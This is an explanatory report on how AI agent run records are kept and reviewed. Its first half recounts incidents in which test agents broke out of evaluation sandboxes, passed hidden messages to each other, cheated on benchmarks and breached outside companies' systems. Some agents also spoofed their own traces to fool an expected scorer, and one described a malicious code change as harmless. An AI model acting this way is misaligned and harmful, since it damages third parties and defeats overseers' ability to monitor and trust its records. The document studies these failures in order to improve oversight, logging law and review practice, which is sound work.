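The most thoroughly documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside account based on records that OpenAI showed them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research,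 both AI safety organisations.

### The sequence of the incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The agents worked in separate environments that were meant to have no access to the internet or to each other. But they shared a service for installing software packages, and some discovered they could use it to leave each other messages.

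Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to generate the flags. They believed that a scorer would read their traces and reject any flag obtained this way, but OpenAI was not running such a check.

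Wijk and colleagues could establish the main order of events with some confidence. The main message board opened late on 8 July. The attack on Hugging Face began early on 11 July, and hundreds of agents joined it that day. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Two companies with half the record each

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reconstructed it from its own logs. It recovered more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind them, but it did not know which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In terms of Nian and colleagues' framework, Hugging Face had recovered the actions but could not trace responsibility beyond its own systems.

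OpenAI held the other half of the evidence without knowing it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Its responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service.

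Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could then connect the two sets of records. It announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A more detailed log at Hugging Face would probably not have shortened the delay, because OpenAI held the missing information.

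### Who granted access, and on what terms

The outside investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves, so they depended on OpenAI for everything they read. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, which covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed.

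OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. They acknowledge that some judgement calls in the drafting were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. The report is therefore best treated as independent analysis of evidence that OpenAI supplied.

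The investigators spent six days at OpenAI in three visits, and what they could establish changed each time.

| Visit | Traces available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, later about 285 | Too little time with the larger set for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Kinds of message and agents' ethical reasoning clearer; sophistication of the coordination still unclear |
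| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Order of the agents' joint projects established; false entries discovered in the traces |

Each trace contained one agent's actions and full reasoning text and was often millions of tokens long, so access to computing power mattered as well as access to data. If each trace had five million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would mean processing 6.5 billion tokens. That would have taken nearly three hours under the usage limit on the first visit and about 16 minutes under the limit on the third.

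### From 1.2 million entries to about 700 participants

OpenAI copied the storage area that had served as the main message board. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages. Wijk and colleagues examined the other entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like intentional communication.

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents had to split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. A program sorted and reassembled the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The unsorted entries probably contained a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, which would bring the combined total to over 70,000.

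To find the agents behind the messages, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym traces from 7 to 13 July for the board's location followed by "zz". The search found 1,196 traces, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the overlapping earlier set, the investigators had about 1,300 traces. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents took part on the board.

They then had GPT-5.6 Sol read every trace in sections and list any entries in which the agent attacked Hugging Face or clearly aided the attack. For each entry, it explained what was happening and rated the importance from 1 to 5. This search indicated that roughly 700 agents had taken part.

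The figure of 700 includes agents that only helped prepare the attack, for instance by searching for exposed credentials. The investigators don't give an error rate, and similar searches both included wrong results and missed real ones. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. A search for agents that tampered with traces missed one that the investigators knew had done so. The evidence that hundreds of agents took part is strong, but the true number could easily be noticeably higher or lower than 700.

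How willing the agents seem also depends on which agents are counted. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack, but the 1,200 include agents whose runs had ended by 10 July and so could not have joined. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

### Checking whether the record was complete

The accuracy of a participant count depends on how complete the set of traces is. The investigators tested their set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six of the authors, then repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25% of them. The investigators had been working with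 traces of less than a third of the relevant activity.

During the third visit, the investigators used the same test to find the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though with one message in a sample of 100 left unattributed, the true figure could still be about 95%. Because some traces had gaps or ended early, the investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

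This test is a good model for other reviews because it uses one record to measure what another is missing. However, it can't detect messages that never reached the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, and the investigators relied partly on OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the package service.

### Rebuilding the times

The traces gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the actual time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140, step 110 would get an estimated time of 14:05. But if step 105 alone had taken 15 minutes, step 110 would have happened at about 14:16.

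The method for estimating missing times was tested by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. They are accurate enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents had an idea first if they posted it a minute apart.

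### False entries and unreliable readers

Some agents had deliberately made their own traces less reliable. They expected a scorer to read the traces, so they developed ways to make a trace show one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 traces, or about 7%. In one trace, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

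All the cases of tampering that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Skilful tampering might leave no trace, but the investigators argue that if it had occurred, they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate quality too. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when the software wrote them. To detect them, a reviewer would need a second record of the same command, made by software that the agent could not access.

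OpenAI reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found the false outputs in the traces that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if those logs differ from the traces, but readers can't tell from the two reports whether they do.

The investigators' first search for deception missed the false entries. They found the 96 traces only after a closer look at its successor turned up some examples and they searched specifically for tampering. Many of these traces had contained the evidence all along.

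They also had to rely on AI for most of the reading. The audit agents, which also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The investigators themselves mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of a joint project until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

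One error was harder to spot because the audit agent tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In that trace, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. The audit agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second audit agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no specific instance of it lying.

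### What the agents were after

The investigators had an audit agent examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons that appeared in their reasoning text. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' traces | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
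| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent has 3.7 labels, so the table does not identify what made any particular agent join. The audit agent also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or traces for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they write that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

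The published accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026) likewise reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report and who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

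The difference affects how to prevent similar incidents. If the agents were mostly trying to get the answers, protecting the answers would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, telling them truthfully that nobody would check their traces might have kept them away from Hugging Face, though it would also have made cheating easier.

Reasoning text can leave out what drove a decision, so reading more of it may not settle the matter. The investigators could have learned more by giving the model the same context without the messages about the scorer and counting how often it still joined. But OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model and blocked access to it after the incident, a sensible safety measure that also prevented the investigators from running this experiment.

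### Questions the investigation left open

The investigators don't know why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. An outside process probably ended them, in which case the explanation would be in the logs of whatever system did it rather than in the agents' traces. Because the agents were stopped, nobody can say whether they would eventually have managed to cheat on their tasks.

Other questions were outside the agreed scope, including whether the agents had attacked unrelated targets and how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI partly answered the second question by reviewing reasoning text from one of the training runs behind the internal model. It found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The outside investigators did not check these findings. According to The Decoder, METR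 had estimated that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Warnings that people had already read

The delay was not simply a matter of unread logs. OpenAI describes several earlier occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem.

| Date | What staff saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | None described |
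| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken over the package service | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

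The main finding in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one it failed to act on. Two weeks before the attack, responders had an adequate record, read it quickly and correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but they mistakenly judged that the run could continue.

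The responders made that judgement without knowing what would follow, so it is easy to be too hard on it now. There is also no figure for how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents either did not know about the message board or did not see its significance, so the people who understood the facts were apparently not the ones who could have seen why they mattered.

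OpenAI also claims that the monitoring of reasoning text it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI built the monitor and tested it on an incident it already knew about. An alert on 10 July would also have helped only if it had led to a better response than the one on 27 June.

### Anthropic's stored evaluations

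*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, reports that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by going back through stored traces that apparently nobody had read for this purpose.

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted the search. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began searching on 23 July, had identified the three incidents by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went unrecognised at Anthropic for 12 to 16 weeks, but was found within about two days once the search began.

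The amount of material was not a serious obstacle. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and that six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A targeted search for signs of internet access is far more practical, but someone must first suspect that the test environment can reach the internet.

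The affected organisations could not be relied on to raise the alarm either. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had deleted its traces after a month, the April incident might have stayed unknown.

### The Medicare portal

In another OpenAI case, the affected party learned of the incident after a longer delay. The access to an Australian Medicare portal took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after OpenAI found out. The dates don't show whether a usable record had gone unread since June or what led OpenAI to it. Better searching could shorten the delay before OpenAI found out, but only a faster decision to report could shorten the delay after that.

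### Incidents that nobody has looked for

The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases show that people can usefully reconstruct complicated incidents from stored traces. The reconstructions allowed OpenAI to identify its own agents as the intruders and Anthropic to warn two organisations that were unaware of the incidents. In both cases, though, the investigators started with a good question prompted by an alert or another company's announcement.

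Published cases don't show how many incidents remain undiscovered in logs. From outside, a company that has never searched its evaluations looks the same as one that searched and found nothing, because neither has anything to disclose. Lowenstein Sandler rightly cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. Anthropic's six runs also don't give an incident rate for its own evaluations without an estimate of how many its search missed. Anthropic could estimate that number by planting a few known breaches among the stored traces before searching.

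It is also hard to tell from these cases how good a record has to be, because nobody investigated the same incident twice, once with full traces and once with less. The three visits to OpenAI come closest. The investigators understood much more with 1,300 traces than with 285, but by the third visit they also had more computing power, better methods and two earlier drafts. A fairer test would give separate teams different versions of the same stored record, one complete and one without reasoning text or tool results, and compare their verdicts. Chen and colleagues did this with an automated fault-finder, and researchers could do the same with people, using the traces from a closed incident.

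## What the law requires of run records, and how organisations review them

Anthropic could find its April incident in July because it had kept the traces. Companies can often choose how long to keep traces, but the European Union's AI Act will restrict that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the Act's logging rules would not give the manager a better trace.

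The duties do not apply yet, so nobody can yet measure how they affect review. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to an online edition of *Article 12*.

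The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys an agent to screen job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### What each article requires

Under *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. They must also provide a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose.

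The Act does not list what most systems have to log. For the applicant-screening agent, a provider would have to decide whether to store the full context of each step or only the tool calls. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. Several of the guide's suggestions concern how developers built the model. Its "run id", for example, identifies the process that generated the model, so it would not help reconstruct what an agent did with one applicant.

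The law sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A reviewer could use this to recheck a reported match, but not to find a person the system had failed to recognise, because the minimum includes input data only where there was a match. The log also need not record what the verifiers looked at or how long they took.

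Engineers who design a log around the Act should check that they are reading the final version. Algolia's *Article 12*, an online copy, uses earlier wording that refers to Articles 65, 61 and 29, which are Articles 79, 72 and 26 in the final Act. The three purposes of logging are nearly the same in both versions, so a proposal based on the draft can look right but refer to the wrong duties.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions that deployers can understand. Where relevant, these must describe the mechanisms that let deployers "properly collect, store and interpret the logs". The instructions could explain, for example, that status code 7 means a refused payment, so that a reviewer would have less to guess. But the article does not require providers to test whether deployers can then read a log correctly, although a quiz like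 the one for VibeTrace would check this with little effort.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. These requirements come closer to meaningful review than anything in Article 12, but they mainly apply while the system is in use, and someone who reads a stored trace a month later can no longer stop the run.

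Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

| Article | Who has the duty | Record | Interpretation | Competent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
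| 12 (logging) | Provider | Yes | No | No |
| 13 (instructions) | Provider | No | Yes, for outputs and, where relevant, logs | No |
| 14 (oversight) | Provider, through design | No | Yes, for outputs | In part: a person must be able to oversee the system |
| 19 (retention) | Provider | Yes, for at least six months | No | No |
| 26 (use) | Deployer | Yes, for at least six months | No | Yes, for oversight during use |

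A six-month retention period would have been long enough for Anthropic to find its April incident, but GitHub's 90-day limit might not have been. The words "under their control" matter for agents because the exact text the model received may exist only on a model supplier's server, where the deployer can't preserve it.

A deployer that never checked how its system was working would probably breach its duty to monitor it. But none of the five articles specifies what share of runs someone must read afterwards, or how accurate that reader must be.

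The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it, and now they only have to take measures to support its development. The preamble cites the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. The change may matter less for reviewing runs than it seems, because in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew more Python fixed more hidden defects, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. An employer choosing someone to check the applicant-screening agent might do better with an experienced recruiter than with an AI expert.

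A technical standard could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reports that no ISO standard for such logging was final in May 2026. This evidence is weak and several months old, but it is consistent with the Omnibus, whose preamble states that the preparation of standards is late. Sharif's log format and similar internet drafts are only proposals. Until a standard exists, two vendors could both claim to comply with Article 12 even if a reviewer could reconstruct a run from only one vendor's log.

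### What developers and companies report doing

Few organisations publish how they review their agents' runs, so most of the evidence comes from asking people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and referrals, and found that developers outside Microsoft were often reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements. Most participants had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents daily.

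These developers put a good deal of work in before a run starts. They write standing instructions, forbid certain actions, agree a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces so that each is easier to check. They rarely watch the agent work, and most never look at its reasoning text unprompted. Review mainly happens at the end, and many of them rely on rules of thumb:

- If the plan was good, the work probably is too.
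- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look at the changes or the agent's summary will reveal any problem.
- In an unfamiliar field, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Some developers were much stricter. One reads and approves every line because colleagues rely on him to know exactly what the code does. Another also reviewed every line of a feature he shipped, and reported that "they looked legit", but he hadn't known the programming language a month earlier. Reading every line clearly meant something different for each of them.

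Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That seems a fair explanation of why people use them, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts work. In the tests of verification, relying on sensible-looking steps or passing checks let wrong results through. One developer gives the same prompt to two different agents and trusts the result more when they agree, but models from different companies can make the same mistake.

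Repeated corrections make the problem worse. When a developer asks the agent to fix one thing, it may change code elsewhere, so she has to review everything again. A tool that reliably showed what had changed since her last review would remove much of that work, but she would still have to check whether a small change had broken other code.

Interviews can show which habits exist and how people justify them, but seventeen are too few to show how common a habit is. Developers who rely on spot checks also don't know what they missed. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the admissions of skimming are probably more reliable than the claims of reading every line.

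Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, offer broader but shallower evidence. From 28 July to 29 October 2025, they surveyed people who build agents, recruiting through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media. Of 306 valid responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed the developers of 20 deployed systems.

In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", in the words of the abstract. These figures appear to show close human control, but both need careful interpretation.

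Every question was optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps. An intervention also isn't necessarily a review, because typing the next instruction counts as an intervention even if the person hasn't read the previous ten steps. The median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data had 59 actions, but a session can include several interventions, so the two figures don't conflict.

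The 74% who reported using human evaluation are about 23 of 31 respondents. They could choose more than one method, and 52% of respondents chose evaluation by another AI model. The answers therefore show that people are involved in most of these evaluations, but not that they do most of the evaluating. The answers also cover testing during development, so a team could report human evaluation even if no one had ever read a run from ordinary use. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

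According to the interviews, teams often give the agent read-only access, or have it recommend an action that an engineer then carries out, so review comes before any harm. Many companies have time for this, since 66% of surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond. Someone can sign insurance paperwork in the morning that an agent prepared overnight, but there is no time for review while a voice agent is talking to a customer.

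All this dates from 2025. Pan and colleagues treat their numbers as evidence about how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed rates.

### Reading every run, a sample or the flagged ones

The hours that review takes each day are easy to calculate:

hours = runs per day × share of runs read × seconds per run / 3,600

Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took about 230 seconds per run. At that pace, reading 200 runs a day takes nearly 13 hours, more than one and a half full-time jobs without breaks. If a clerk could process a refund herself in four minutes, reviewing every refund would use up nearly all the time the agent had saved.

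With the ordinary trace, those participants caught 54% of wrong answers and rejected 8% of right ones. The table applies these rates to an invented day with 200 runs, ten of them wrong. In this example, an alert fires on six of the wrong runs and ten of the right ones.

| Method | Runs read | Hours | Wrong runs caught | Right runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 200 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 |
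| Random sample of 20 | 20 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Read the runs with an alert | 16 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Alerts plus 10 random others | 26 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Reviewers who read every run would still miss almost half the wrong ones in this example, and about three quarters of the runs they rejected would be fine. The real result could easily be worse, because half the answers in the study were wrong and reviewers may grow less alert when bad runs are rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a small study in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

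A random sample catches very little and almost always misses rare failures. Its advantage is that it gives an estimate for all the runs, including the kinds of failure nobody thought of. The estimate has to allow for errors by the reviewer. Suppose she reads 100 random runs and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all runs is wrong and she catches a share *c* of those she reads, the chance of such a clean result is

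(1 − *cp*)¹⁰⁰

The chance of finding no errors in 100 sampled runs falls to 5% when *p* is about 3% if the reviewer is perfect (*c* = 1), and when *p* is about 5.5% if the reviewer catches 54% of errors. A company that reported "no errors in 100 sampled runs" could therefore plausibly have errors in one run in 20.

Alerts make the best use of the reviewer's hour in this example only because it assumes a good alert. Alerts miss any failure that nobody wrote a rule for, and a company that reads only flagged runs never learns how many failures it misses. An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, so someone who opened only those runs would have missed more than two thirds of the failures. These flags arose within the runs, so alerts designed to catch failures might do better. An alert also doesn't help if the response to it is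 wrong, as it was at OpenAI on 27 June.

Simple alerts can still be useful. Wang and colleagues also searched for crashes in the logs of 58 failed runs by one agent system. In 26 of them, the model supplier's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A rule that flagged any answer issued after a crash would have caught all 26 without anyone having to judge the answers.

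Risky actions are another good trigger for review. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied coding sessions containing 355,942 actions, of which 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Checking those would take about 19 hours, assuming a minute each. Reading all 5,851 sessions would take about 374 hours at 230 seconds each, and probably far more because many were long. If the log records approvals, the shop could likewise have software check every refund above $100 for one, which would cover that rule completely.

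Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine the methods. An AI model rates its confidence in each of the agent's responses, experts check those with low ratings, and people also read a random sample of the rest. In the example above, reviewing ten random runs as well as the alerts catches almost no extra errors, but over several weeks it shows the company whether the runs without an alert are as good as it assumes.

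### Logging duties and the appearance of accountability

Critics can argue that logging duties create an appearance of accountability. Under the AI Act, a company could store every log for six months, supply clear instructions and appoint a trained overseer without anyone reading a stored run. After an accident, it could still produce extensive records. Dhanorkar and colleagues make a related criticism. They think rules on oversight assume that it is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice, and they expect legal duties to clash with the shortcuts that developers described to them.

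Recording reviewers' names can make a review look more careful than it was. A biometric log may show that two people confirmed a match, and a court or a newspaper might take that as proof of careful checking, even if each person clicked "confirm" after three seconds. In that case, the log would mostly make it easier to blame them.

However, an unread record can still be read later. Anthropic had kept evaluation traces that nobody was reading, so it could search them when OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to.

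Logging can also expose a lack of review. If the software records when a reviewer opens and approves each run, an auditor may discover that she approved 200 runs in 20 minutes, an average of six seconds each. Without those entries, the company could simply state that a person had checked every run.

The critics are right that a stored log does not show that anyone reviewed the run. That is a reason to demand evidence of review as well, but not a reason to keep fewer logs. The case for fewer logs would be stronger if companies that had to spend more on logging then spent less on reading the logs. This is possible, but there is no data on it. A regulator could guard against it by requiring companies to report how many runs people read, how they chose those runs, and how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers found.

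### Privacy and confidentiality

Organisations also have good reasons to keep less. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. A log with the full context of every step includes everything the agent retrieved, even documents that turned out to be irrelevant. If an agent reads 30 medical files to answer a question about one patient, its log contains all 30, where more people may be able to open them and a thief can find them in one place.

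Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed didn't know what happened to the data they sent to a model's supplier, and were particularly worried about customers' data. Companies often deal with this by contract. One team that handles medical records has an agreement that bars the supplier from training models on them. Such an agreement doesn't specify how long the supplier keeps the records or which of its employees can read them.

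A company can also keep a full record but show reviewers only part of it. The manager needs the refund amount, the text of the policy page and any approval, but not the customer's address or card number. The shop could hide those details in everyday review and open the full log only after a complaint, with a second person's consent. It could also delete message texts after a month and keep the list of actions for longer, but a reviewer might then be unable to judge a run that is questioned after the texts are gone.

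Redacting data works badly when the data is what the reviewer has to judge. If an agent must not reveal anything that could identify a customer, software that blacks out every name and address also removes the evidence of a breach. Somebody has to see the original text to tell whether the agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger, and this exposes the customer's details to one more person.
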